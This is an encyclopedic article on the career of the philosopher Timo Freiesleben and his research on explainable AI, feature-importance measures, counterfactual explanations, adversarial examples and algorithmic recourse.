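# Timo Freiesleben: career and work in the philosophy of machine learning

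## Education, posts and collaborators

Timo Freiesleben is a German philosopher of machine learning. He is a postdoctoral researcher at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), a centre at LMU Munich for philosophy that uses logic and mathematics. On his staff page, *Dr. Timo Freiesleben*, he names two main questions: how machine learning affects science and its goals, and what the conceptual foundations of machine learning are as a scientific discipline in its own right. Most of his papers have co-authors, many of them statisticians or computer scientists. On the *Research* page of his personal website, he calls himself "a mediator between disciplines" and complains that core concepts in the field, such as interpretability and benchmarks, are often only vaguely defined. He thinks machine learning may remain "mere engineering" without better definitions.

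A machine learning model is a function fitted to data that maps input features to a prediction. The features might be a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and the prediction the risk of a stroke within five years. A learning algorithm starts from a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the function's outputs are close to the known outcomes in past cases. If the form is simple, a person can read the result. A linear model with five features has five weights, and each weight is the change in the prediction when its feature increases by one unit. A deep neural network can have millions of parameters, and a doctor can learn nothing from any single one, even with access to them all. Philosophers and engineers call such a model opaque, or a black box. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*,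 Beisbart (2026) gives this opacity, together with the achievements of AI, as the reason to study how much AI can contribute to knowledge.

Explainable AI (XAI), also called interpretable machine learning, covers methods meant to make a model's behaviour or predictions understandable. One method shuffles the values of a single feature among the cases and measures how much worse the model then predicts. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to differ for the model to give another output, for example that a loan applicant would have been accepted with an income 5,000 euros higher. Both are called explanations, although the first is about the model's performance over many cases and the second is about one person's result. Much of Freiesleben's work starts from this loose use of the term.

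### From mathematics to a doctorate on explanation

Freiesleben studied mathematics at the University of Tübingen from October 2012 to September 2016, according to the January 2024 version of his *Curriculum Vitae*. He wrote his bachelor's thesis, *Ramification and Arithmetic Schemes*, under Jürgen Hausen. Its subject belongs to the part of number theory that uses geometry. Ramification is, roughly, what happens when a prime number acquires a repeated factor in a larger number system. For example, 2 = −i(1 + i)² in a system that includes i, the square root of −1. His later papers don't draw on this subject directly. He also spent an exchange year in Oslo from August 2015, focusing on mathematical logic and computability theory, which are closer to his later work.

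In October 2016 he moved to LMU Munich for a master's degree in logic and philosophy of science at the MCMP, which he finished in September 2018. Rush Stewart and Hannes Leitgeb supervised his thesis, *Incorporating Intuitions into Decision Making Rationally*. During the degree he was also a teaching assistant for mathematics department courses on analysis, linear algebra and topology. He then enrolled in computer science at LMU for a year, took courses on deep learning and left without a degree. During that year he also worked as a software developer on MEMAP, a platform for matching local supply and demand of electricity and heat. In the same year he won third prize in a start-up competition with a team that had designed a camera board to detect violence while preserving data privacy.

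Freiesleben began his doctorate in October 2019 at LMU's Graduate School of Systemic Neurosciences, which paid him a three-year stipend in neurophilosophy. His main supervisors were Stephan Hartmann, who heads the MCMP, and Álvaro Tejero-Cantero, who leads a group in Tübingen on the use of machine learning in science. His original plan helps explain why he pursued a thesis on machine learning at a neuroscience school. In the *Curriculum Vitae* he posted in late 2021, he still described his project as "Counterfactual Explanations in XAI Inspired by Human Information Processing". Judging by that title, he planned to model one type of explanation on how people process information, which is partly a problem for psychologists.

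The thesis he finished in May 2023 has a different title, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* The title no longer refers to a single method or to the human recipient of explanations. The question is now whether XAI methods give users information about the model or about the part of the world that the model predicts. Freiesleben gives no reason for the change in either CV, but his publications had already changed direction by 2021. Of the five papers he listed that year, one compares counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong) and one is about advice for people rejected by an automated system. The other three are about broader tools for interpreting models, such as measures of feature importance. Judging by their titles, none of the five is a study of human information processing.

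### Tübingen

Freiesleben began his first postdoctoral job in October 2022, the month after his stipend ended and seven months before the date he gives for the end of his doctorate. He returned to Tübingen to join the Machine Learning for Science cluster, a large research centre funded under Germany's Excellence Strategy, where Tejero-Cantero was already based.

The Carl Zeiss Foundation paid his salary through a project called "Certification and Foundations of Safe Machine Learning Systems in Healthcare". The foundation gave the project five million euros over six years, according to the University of Tübingen's announcement, *Safe AI systems and their certification in the healthcare sector* (2021). The project's spokesperson was the computer scientist Matthias Hein. Its partners were the university hospital's departments of radiology and ophthalmology and three start-ups, one of which develops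 software to detect breast cancer. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, joined to help develop the certification protocols.

In the University of Tübingen project *Certification and Foundations of Safe Machine Learning Systems in Healthcare*, "safe" has a medical and regulatory sense. The project description lists the properties that researchers are to study and, where possible, certify. Diagnoses should be robust to natural and adversarial changes to the input. The system should signal when it is uncertain so that a human can step in. Clinicians and patients should both get explanations they can use, and the researchers should expose any bias they cannot remove. The project also covers trade-offs among these aims, such as between fairness and accuracy, which is where philosophers can contribute.

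Freiesleben's part was titled "Algorithmic Fairness in Healthcare". His publications with the philosopher Thomas Grote, his closest colleague in Tübingen, were mostly on other topics. The two published a theory of robustness in 2023 and, with Philipp Berens, a 2024 comment on the reliability of foundation models (large models that users adapt to many tasks) in medicine. Grote had long been familiar with medical AI, and his earlier articles deal with randomised trials of AI systems, how clinicians should treat an algorithm's advice, and uncertainty in diagnosis. He has since moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg.

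### The return to Munich

Freiesleben returned to LMU during 2025, perhaps as early as April. The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy advertised a three-year postdoc in Tom Sterkenburg's research group, starting on 1 April 2025 (*Postdoctoral Position in Epistemology of Machine Learning at the MCMP*, 2024). The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a network of AI researchers in the city, lists Freiesleben as a postdoc on its page for the group, *Tom Sterkenburg*. April is an inference, because the advertisement doesn't name the person hired and MCML doesn't give his starting date.

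Other sources from the same year link him to Tübingen. His slides for *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a talk with Sebastian Zezulka on 21 February 2025, list Tübingen as his affiliation, which fits a move in April. At the end of May, however, LMU Munich still put "Tübingen" after his name in the programme of a workshop he helped organise, and he taught a seminar in Tübingen that summer. The AI Fundamentalists, a podcast, introduced him as a postdoc in Tübingen who was also a member of the LMU team, so the change may have been gradual. The October 2025 preprint of the benchmark paper lists his affiliation as LMU. His homepage, *Webpage of Timo Freiesleben*, names only the Tübingen post, but the CV linked there dates from January 2024, so the page does not help date the move.

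He was still at LMU in the second half of 2026. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka 2025) lists the MCMP as his affiliation in its final version, which the journal accepted on 10 August 2026. If he holds the post that LMU advertised in *Postdoctoral researcher in epistemology of machine learning*, the university must have extended it, because the first term was set to end in March 2026, with an option of 24 more months.

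Sterkenburg's group is funded by the Emmy Noether Programme of the German Research Foundation (DFG), which lets younger researchers lead their own teams. The project, *From Bias to Knowledge*, runs from 2023 to 2029 and is about inductive bias, the assumptions that allow a learning algorithm to learn. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, and the points alone give no reason to prefer one for predicting the eleventh. An algorithm that fits a straight line or prefers smooth curves therefore builds in an assumption about the world before it receives any data. Sterkenburg uses the mathematical theory of learning to try to clarify what such assumptions are and how they bear on knowledge gained through machine learning.

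Freiesleben approaches the same problem of justification from the practical side. He currently studies benchmarks, the public tests researchers use to rank their models. In their benchmark paper, he and Zezulka write that philosophers who look for mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms have largely overlooked benchmarking. They cite papers by Sterkenburg and by Grote among their examples, so he is working on a gap in his own group's literature.

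### Co-authors and courses

Gunnar König is his most frequent collaborator and co-wrote seven of the fourteen works on Freiesleben's research page. According to his own page, *Gunnar König*, König is a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Tübingen, with Ulrike von Luxburg. He brings expertise in causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone changed a quantity, rather than what merely tends to occur with it. The distinction matters most in their joint work on algorithmic recourse, which is advice to a person on how to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. An applicant can change a feature that the model uses and get a better prediction without becoming better qualified.

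The two also taught together at LMU while they were working on these papers. In the winter of 2020/21 they gave a course on the ethics of AI in the statistics department with Christoph Molnar, Susanne Dandl and Florian Pfisterer. They taught causality and machine learning in the summer of 2021, again with Dandl, and a joint course on explainable AI for philosophers and statisticians in the winter of 2021/22. Freiesleben also taught a course on the philosophy of AI with Hartmann.

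Molnar is a statistician who completed his doctorate at LMU in 2022, on interpretation methods that work for any type of model, and has since worked as a self-employed author. He is best known for the book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and he describes his work as translating academic results into data science practice. In May 2021 he and Freiesleben gave a joint talk at the MCMP on the shift in science from statistics to machine learning. They later wrote and self-published a book on the subject, *Supervised Machine Learning for Science*.

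Zezulka, a doctoral student in Tübingen, has one master's degree in the philosophy of the social sciences and another in psychometrics, econometrics and machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the main idea of their benchmark work from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. They argue that a benchmark score needs the same sort of justification as a score on an intelligence test. In *Teaching*, Zezulka lists their summer 2025 seminar as a course on impossibility theorems and what one can learn from them, with Balthasar Grabmayr as the third instructor.

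### Workshops, reading groups and public statements

Freiesleben knew Sterkenburg before joining the group. The two have run a reading group on the philosophy of machine learning at the MCMP since the summer of 2022, and in June 2022 they organised a workshop on AI in science with Hartmann, for LMU and the University of Cambridge. In Tübingen, Freiesleben started a second reading group with Zezulka and Benedikt Höltgen in the winter of 2022/23. He spoke at the Tübingen workshop "Philosophy of Science Meets Machine Learning" in 2021 and 2022, and organised the 2023 meeting with Grote, Zezulka and Konstantin Genin.

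The workshop of May 2025 was the second in a Munich series on the epistemology and theory of machine learning, which he organised with Sterkenburg and the doctoral student Katia Parshina. He replaced a speaker who had cancelled, and his abstract summarises his general view. He wrote that machine learning "in its raw form" is "a one-trick pony", good at finding patterns but poor at supporting scientific reasoning, so scientists have to add to it. Causal models let them use what they already know and estimate the effect of a treatment, and measures of uncertainty help them judge when to act on a prediction. He also counted interpretability methods among these additions, and said that all of them still need considerable work.

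He has occasionally spoken to audiences outside his field. In June 2022 he sat on a panel at a science summit of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and a year later he sat on one about blind trust in AI at the Helmholtz AI Conference. In November 2023 he took part in a meeting chaired by Emily Sullivan at Utrecht University on a white paper for AI policy. His published views concern what scientists can learn from models and what people can do about automated decisions that go against them. None of the works on his research page is about catastrophic AI risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend).

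## What explanations of a model can tell a scientist

Someone who asks why a model predicts a high risk of stroke may want to learn about the model or about strokes. In his doctoral thesis, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2023), Freiesleben argues that XAI researchers often mix up the two. He distinguishes explanations of the model from explanations of the phenomenon, his term for the real process behind the data. He also distinguishes associations from causes, and together the two distinctions give four things an explanation can be about.

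Suppose that a stroke model has an input for whether a patient takes medication for high blood pressure. The four questions can then have four different answers, all of them true:

| Explanation | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Associative, about the model | Does the model predict a higher risk for patients on the medication? | Yes, on average |
| Causal, about the model | Would the prediction change if someone altered only this entry? | No, if the model relies on age and blood pressure instead |
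| Associative, about the phenomenon | Do patients on the medication have more strokes? | Yes, because most of them have high blood pressure |
| Causal, about the phenomenon | Does taking the medication change a patient's risk? | Yes, it lowers it |

A patient who mistook the association for advice would stop taking the drug. According to the thesis, different people need different rows of this table. A physician who doubts a prediction asks about associations in the model, and an insurer worried about customers gaming the system asks what would change its output. A scientist looking for unknown risk factors asks about associations in the population, while a patient who wants to avoid a stroke asks about causes.

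The thesis collects five papers. Two concern how a scientist can infer associations in the phenomenon from a model, and how uncertain that inference is. A paper on recourse argues that advice to people should rest on causes of the target variable (the real quantity a model is meant to predict), and another defines adversarial examples by the model's error about that variable. The fifth describes common mistakes in using XAI methods. Gunnar König reached a similar view in his thesis, *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2023), where he separates the goals of interpretability before choosing what to estimate.

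### From a neural network to a fact about students

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain how a scientist can get from the model to the phenomenon. The journal *Minds and Machines* published the paper in 2024. Its running example is an imagined researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She has real data on students in Portuguese schools, with 32 attributes for each student and grades from 0 to 20. She starts with a linear model:

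predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a student who is average in Portuguese. The 0.77 means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese score, on average, about three quarters of a point higher in maths. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.91. The paper calls such a model "elementwise representational", because each variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the phenomenon.

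Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the features, and the mean squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of the gain may come from the extra features, since the linear model had only one. No number in the network corresponds to the 0.77. Increasing one weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Ordinary training does not push single weights to stand for anything, and some techniques work against it, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Some researchers still hope to find units that stand for human concepts, which Freiesleben disputes in a separate paper.

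The network as a whole can still carry information about students. The argument comes from statistical decision theory, in which the loss function, which scores the errors during training, determines what the best possible model would output. With squared error, that model outputs the average outcome among cases with the same features. With absolute error it outputs the median, and with some classification losses it outputs the full set of probabilities. A network that Laura trains well on squared error therefore approximates the average maths grade of students with given attributes. Freiesleben and colleagues call this holistic representationality. It depends on a good fit, so a scientist can learn little from a model that predicts badly.

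The paper's procedure has five steps. Laura first states her question formally: what is the expected maths grade Y given the Portuguese grade P, or E[Y | P]? Next she checks that an ideal model could answer it. Her network uses all features X, not only P, but she can average its predictions over students who share a Portuguese grade. For the ideal model m, a standard rule of probability gives

E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P].

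A question about what tutoring would do cannot be answered at this step, because the ideal predictor contains only associations. In the third step she turns the averaging into a procedure that works on any model and gives only a small error in the answer when the model's error is small. The paper calls this procedure a property descriptor.

The fourth step is to estimate the answer from limited data. Few students share any one grade, so Laura adds six copies of the dataset with the Portuguese grades moved up or down by one, two or three points. She justifies this with her knowledge that students have good and bad days and that teachers grade inconsistently. Finally, she computes the uncertainty due to the model and to the limited data. For Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, her curve shows a strong relation with narrow confidence intervals. Outside that range, there are few students and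 the intervals are wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model.

Laura could also have averaged the real maths grades at each Portuguese grade, without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the features are easy to collect but the target variable is expensive to measure or lies in the future. The model can then fill gaps between the observed cases. They advise against the method where a scientist can get the answer more reliably in another way, and they don't claim that the school data require machine learning. Images and sound are harder because scientists ask about things like tumours, while the features of an image are the brightness values of single pixels. The paper leaves open how to translate between the two.

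### Two common measures and correlated features

Scientists who interpret models mostly use ready-made measures. A partial dependence plot (PDP) is a curve showing a model's average prediction as one feature is varied. For a model f, a feature j and n cases, its height at the value z is

PDPⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the other features of case i, which keep their real values. The shuffling method described earlier is called permutation feature importance (PFI), and its formula is

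PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Here L is the loss, E the average over cases, and X̃ⱼ the shuffled feature.

Three invented students have grades of 8, 12 and 16 in Portuguese, and each has the same grade in English and maths. Model A predicts the maths grade as the average of the two language grades, so it makes no errors. The PDP for Portuguese at 16 is the average prediction when every student's Portuguese grade is set to 16 and their English grade stays the same. The predictions are then 12, 14 and 16, which average 14. At 8 the average is 10, so the curve rises by four points, although the real maths grades rise by eight. The PFI measures how much the error rises when the Portuguese grades are shuffled. If the new order is 12, 16 and 8, the predictions become 10, 14 and 12, the squared errors are 4, 4 and 16, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 8. The average rise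 over all six possible orders is about 5.3.

Model B copies the Portuguese grade. It makes the same predictions as Model A for all three students, but its PFI for English is zero and its PDP for English is flat at 12. Both results correctly describe Model B, which ignores English. A scientist who concluded from them that English grades carry no information about maths grades would be wrong.

Shuffling can create cases unlike any in the data, such as a student with a 16 in Portuguese and an 8 in English, and the data don't determine what a model should predict for them. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, warned that shuffling can be highly misleading for this reason when features depend on one another. With height and weight as features, for example, it can produce a person two metres tall who weighs four kilograms.

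Conditional versions of both measures use only realistic combinations. The conditional PDP, the curve Laura computed, runs through 8, 12 and 16 for either grade and either model. The conditional PFI is zero for both grades, because each can be recovered from the other. A zero means only that the feature adds nothing once the model has the rest, and the feature can still be related to the target variable. Conditional versions also need an estimate of which combinations are realistic, and that estimate can be wrong.

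Dependent features are one of eight pitfalls that Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) discuss in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. Others are models that generalise badly, needlessly complex models and interactions between features. Interactions can make an average curve flat, for instance when a feature raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the rest. Expecting one method to serve every purpose and reading an association as a cause are also among the eight, and both come directly from the thesis's distinctions.

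The ordinary PDP can even answer a causal question. It equals the average effect of changing a feature if the model is accurate and the other features meet the back-door criterion. Roughly, they must account for the common causes of the feature and the outcome, and must not include effects of the feature. A scientist needs knowledge from outside the model to judge whether the features meet this criterion.

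### Why one model is not enough

Laura's confidence intervals come from a companion paper, *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines the true value of each measure as the result of applying that measure to the function that gives the real average outcome for each set of features. Nobody knows that function in practice, but the definition makes clear what counts as an error. The estimate can be wrong because the learning algorithm is systematically wrong (bias), because it produced this model rather than another (learner variance), or because the calculation used a limited number of cases.

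Learner variance is the part that scientists tend to overlook. Had Laura trained the network on other students, she would have got different weights and a different curve. If she keeps one network and computes its PDP on more and more cases, the interval shrinks, but she only becomes more certain about that network. The paper therefore recommends training the model about 15 times on different parts of the data and averaging the results. With m refits, the variance of the average is estimated as

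(1/m + n₂/n₁) × s²,

where s² is the variance among the refits, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases for training and testing. The term n₂/n₁ corrects for the fact that the refits share data and so resemble each other. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the data for training, the bracket is 0.65 instead of 0.07, which makes the interval about three times as wide.

Molnar and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 10,000 repetitions. For a linear model and 1,000 cases, drawn without replacement for each refit, the 95% intervals for the PDP contained the right value 33% of the time without the correction and 80% with it. For PFI the figures were 21% and 60%. Even the corrected intervals were therefore too narrow. The "right value" is the average over the models that the algorithm would produce, and it matches the phenomenon only if the algorithm has no bias. This is hard to test, and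 some algorithms are designed with a little bias to make their predictions more stable.

The paper also uses data on 918 heart patients. A single random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) ranked cholesterol among the most important features. The average over 15 forests ranked sex and a measure from the exercise ECG above cholesterol. Only two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of a segment of the ECG, had intervals that excluded zero. A researcher with one forest and no intervals could have reported a finding about cholesterol that depended on how the data were split.

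Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) have since included the corrected intervals for PFI in *xplainfi*, a package for the statistics language R. They cite the companion paper's recommendation of 10 to 15 refits, and the package warns users who choose fewer than 10. It also distinguishes between a feature's importance to one model, to a learning algorithm and in the phenomenon. Users can apply the correction to other measures, though its performance on some of these is less well studied. Three of the package's five authors co-wrote the companion paper, so the package is not evidence of wider adoption.

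### Methods in search of a purpose

A scientist who follows Laura's steps begins with a question, but Freiesleben and König think that much of XAI research begins with a method. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) describes a typical paper, which notes that models are black boxes, appeals to trust or transparency, and presents some mathematics and an attractive picture. It ends with a benchmark that its authors made up and on which their method wins. Readers never learn whom the output would help, or with what. Because the field has no agreed definition of an explanation, Freiesleben and König argue that only a purpose connects a method to the real world. They say researchers should "trash" a technique if they can't think of any use for it.

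No explanation method can serve every purpose, because purposes conflict. For example, someone rejected by a bank cannot become younger, so advice on what to change should leave out age. But if that person wants to contest the decision, age may be the most important thing to mention.

Several of the paper's other complaints follow from this. Researchers can rank prediction models because they know the true outcomes, but they have no true explanation to compare with until someone decides what the explanation is for. If it is for debugging, they can test whether it helps developers find more bugs. Without such a test, researchers tend to prefer explanations that look right. An image with a bird's wing highlighted is convincing because people also look at the wing, but the model may have used something else. Freiesleben and König distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons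 for it, and worry that XAI will become a "trustwashing machine".

They also reject the demand that every XAI paper include a study with human subjects. They think researchers first have to establish what counts as an explanation, which is a conceptual problem, and only then which explanations help people. In his thesis, Freiesleben defends the same order against pragmatic theories of explanation, such as Bas van Fraassen's, according to which something is an explanation only in a context where someone asks a question. Freiesleben can argue that his own emphasis on purpose doesn't concede van Fraassen's point, because the purpose only selects what needs explaining, and whether something explains it is then an objective matter. This reply works well for Laura's curve, whose accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it, but less well when the purpose is to understand a model, because what counts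 as understanding may depend on the person.

The paper is weak evidence about the field. Freiesleben and König chose not to criticise particular papers and did not count how many fit their description, so readers have to rely on the two researchers' experience of workshops and conferences. Their conceptual argument does not depend on how many papers fit the description.

### Prediction and the other aims of science

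In *Supervised Machine Learning for Science*, Molnar and Freiesleben argue, with qualifications, that the strong focus on prediction that machine learning has brought to science can be justified. They see prediction as one aim among several, but think researchers can recover much of what it leaves out by adding methods for interpretation, causal inference and robustness.

In the podcast episode *Supervised machine learning for science with Christoph Molnar and Timo Freiesleben*, Freiesleben told the hosts, Clark and Mangalik, that besides predicting things, scientists want to control, explain and reason about them. Suppose, he said, a social scientist finds that working-class children are less likely to finish a degree. Someone interested only in prediction might invest in the children of academics, who are more likely to succeed, but making society more equal requires knowing what causes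 the difference. Scientists traditionally start with a simple model that they understand and make it more complex, whereas machine learning starts with a complex model that predicts well. For Freiesleben, "the big open question" was whether scientists can then also get causal understanding.

A model can also predict well for bad reasons. Freiesleben gave the example of medical images on which doctors had left marks. A model could score almost perfectly by detecting the marks and then fail at another hospital. Molnar described the opposite case from prediction competitions, where he would spend a day building a feature that he was sure would help, and the model would get slightly worse. Scientists can therefore use a model to test what experts believe, although a feature may also fail to help because other features already contain the same information.

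### Objections

Critics of XAI disagree about whether it can be repaired. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) traces XAI's failures partly to confusion about levels of explanation and about causation, much as Freiesleben's thesis does. It concludes that the problems go beyond implementation and that the field needs a new paradigm. Freiesleben's work on PDP and PFI is a counterexample to the broadest form of this claim, because it states what these two existing methods estimate and measures the error. But this work covers only a small part of XAI.

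*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adopts holistic representationality to defend methods that explain a model after training. Oh argues that approximate explanations can yield scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test the resulting hypotheses. This standard is looser than Freiesleben's. Oh relies on later experiments to catch errors, while Laura's procedure specifies in advance what quantity she is estimating. The two approaches are compatible, and a scientist would want both, because a narrow interval around an association can't replace an experiment.

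Oh also discusses the most serious mathematical objection, a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods for dividing a prediction among its features, such as SHAP, can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a neural network behaves. They also found that methods designed for a specific task can do much better. Oh takes this as support for Freiesleben's approach, and it does support starting from a question, but the proof also creates a difficulty for him. The scientific-inference paper lists a conditional method related to SHAP as a valid way to answer what each feature's "fair share" in a prediction is. That may be correct as mathematics, but few scientists ask about fair shares, and those who read the numbers as showing what would happen if a feature changed are making the kind of inference that the theorem shows can be unreliable.

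The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this whole approach, arguing that people should use models that are interpretable from the start and that these can be as accurate as black boxes. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that such models would be preferable, but think that some phenomena are too complex or too poorly understood for them. The heart data fit Rudin's argument better. Molnar and colleagues had their researcher choose the random forest because its error was 0.125, against 0.130 for logistic regression, a standard model with readable weights. The difference is so small that most scientists would be better off using logistic regression.

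## Recourse, adversarial examples and robustness

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) asks what separates the two, using the case of a woman who applies for a loan on a bank's website. She enters her age, salary, savings, open loans and number of pets, and a machine learning model rejects her. She asks what would have changed the decision. One true answer is that the model would have accepted her with a salary 5,000 euros higher and one fewer open loan. Another is that it would have accepted her if she had claimed to own two more pets. The first answer is a counterfactual explanation, and the second describes how to create an adversarial example.

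### One search for advice and attacks

The question is difficult because researchers can find both with the same calculation. They look for the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y*),

where x is the original application, f the model and y* the outcome they want. The first term measures how far x′ is from the original, the second measures how far the model's output is from y*, and λ sets the balance. The formula doesn't mention whether the woman would repay the loan. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also consider the two formally equivalent. They think the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people, who can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in hundreds of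 pixels.

Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a perfect model, which is right about every input that has a right answer. The search still finds counterfactuals for this model, for example by turning an image of a 3 into a similar image that really is a 9. But nobody can fool the model, so it has no adversarial examples, and counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same thing. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different prediction, and an adversarial example as an input within some chosen distance whose prediction is both different and wrong.

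If the woman could not have repaid the loan, the invented pets change the prediction but not the target variable. If the bank was wrong to reject her, the same lie makes the prediction correct, so it isn't an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. Most people would still say that she tricked the bank. Freiesleben can accept that his definition excludes this case, because he wants one that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

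The definition also helps explain why the search tends to produce attacks when the input is an image and advice when it is a loan application. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and only a tiny fraction of all possible images of that size look like real digits. The nearest image with a different prediction is therefore probably unlike the training data, and the model is unreliable on such images. A loan application has few entries, and researchers usually search for changes to only one or two of them. Freiesleben points out, against Browne and Swift, that researchers have also attacked models with meaningful features by changing entries that experts consider irrelevant.

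Freiesleben adds a second, minor difference. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, but an adversarial example works even if a closer one exists. Suppose a woman is refused a loan by a model that ignores gender, and the counterfactual she receives describes a man with a higher salary. She would wrongly conclude that her gender contributed to the refusal.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. This is compatible with Freiesleben's view, since one method can produce two kinds of thing. But a bank then can't tell from its method whether it is giving people advice or teaching them to fool the model, and has to know something about the target variable.

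### Advice that improves the applicant

Even honest advice can fail in practice. Freiesleben notes that the woman may need five years to raise her salary, and the bank may then reject her because of her age. Causal recourse, a method by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by recommending actions and accounting for how a change in one feature affects the others, but it still aims only at a better prediction.

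König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup think this is the wrong aim in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022). They distinguish acceptance, a favourable prediction, from improvement, a favourable value of the target variable. Gaming is acceptance without improvement. Suppose the bank's model also counts small transactions, because reliable borrowers often make many. The woman could raise her chance of approval by making twenty transfers in an afternoon. She would not have lied, but she would be no more likely to repay.

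König and colleagues argue that advice to game the model is bad for either the bank or the applicant. If the bank promises to honour the advice, it commits itself to wrong predictions. Without that promise, the applicant may follow the advice and still be rejected by the next version of the model. They accept, however, that gaming can be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

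Their method recommends the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ.

Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, x is her current application, and do(a) means that she carries out action a. The bank chooses γ, for example 0.95. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the method never recommends making small transfers if they are merely a sign of reliability.

A bank needs a lot of causal knowledge to calculate this probability. The individual version requires a full structural causal model, with equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved influences. The group version requires only a graph of what causes what and the assumption that no unobserved factor influences more than one of the variables. This version estimates an action's effect among people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged, so the bank would tell the woman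 how well the action works for people like her.

Improvement also has to lead to acceptance. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement γ, and the bank accepts scores above a threshold t, the probability of acceptance η satisfies

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

This follows because accepted applicants score at most 1 and rejected ones at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. With t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted if γ = 0.95, but the guarantee falls to 50% if γ = 0.75. For the group version, an ideal ordinary model has the required average score. For the individual version, the guarantee requires a special model that also uses the applicant's earlier application and what she has done since.

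König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. The table gives the results for the individual versions with a target of 95%. "Accepted by a refit" is the share accepted by other, about equally accurate models trained on the same data.

| Data | Improved: causal recourse | Improved: ICR | Accepted by a refit: causal recourse | Accepted by a refit: ICR | Cost: causal recourse | Cost: ICR |
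|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 49% | 95% | 67% | 99% | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | 23% | 96% | 73% | 98% | 2.18 | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 98% | 66% | 98% | 0.11 | 11.23 |
| Covid infection | 0% | 95% | 99% | 95% | 0.54 | 1.97 |

The original models accepted everyone who followed causal recourse and at least 95% of those who followed ICR. On the programming data, applicants who followed causal recourse polished their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and none became qualified. Those who followed ICR got a degree or more experience, at about a hundred times the cost. König and colleagues set these costs themselves, so the ratio is weak evidence about real applicants.

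They conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who followed advice that games the original model, but in their Covid data 99% were still accepted. The experiments also assume that the causal knowledge is correct, so they show that the method works as intended under its own assumptions, but not how much harm a wrong causal graph would do.

ICR isn't meant for people who want to contest a decision. König and colleagues give the example of a person refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid.

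### When many applicants follow the advice

Gaming advice did well on the Covid data partly because the new models learned from the same data as the old one. A bank that retrains its model will also use data on people who have followed its advice. In an example from the ICR paper, a hospital admits only visitors without Covid symptoms, and rejected visitors take cough drops to hide theirs. The model's accuracy on these visitors falls from 95% to 5%. Once the hospital retrains the model on a mixture of old and new data, it rejects everyone who isn't vaccinated, with or without symptoms.

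*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), which has Freiesleben among its five authors, develops this example into a theory. It calls advice performatively valid if an ideal retrained model still accepts everyone who follows the advice and whom the original model would then have accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who took the advice.

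They prove that, if there are no unobserved common causes, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. First, it may tell people to change effects of the target variable. If thousands of applicants make small transfers, the transfers no longer indicate reliability, and the bank's next model will give them less weight or ignore them. Second, effects may influence who receives advice or what it recommends, in which case even advice to change a cause can fail.

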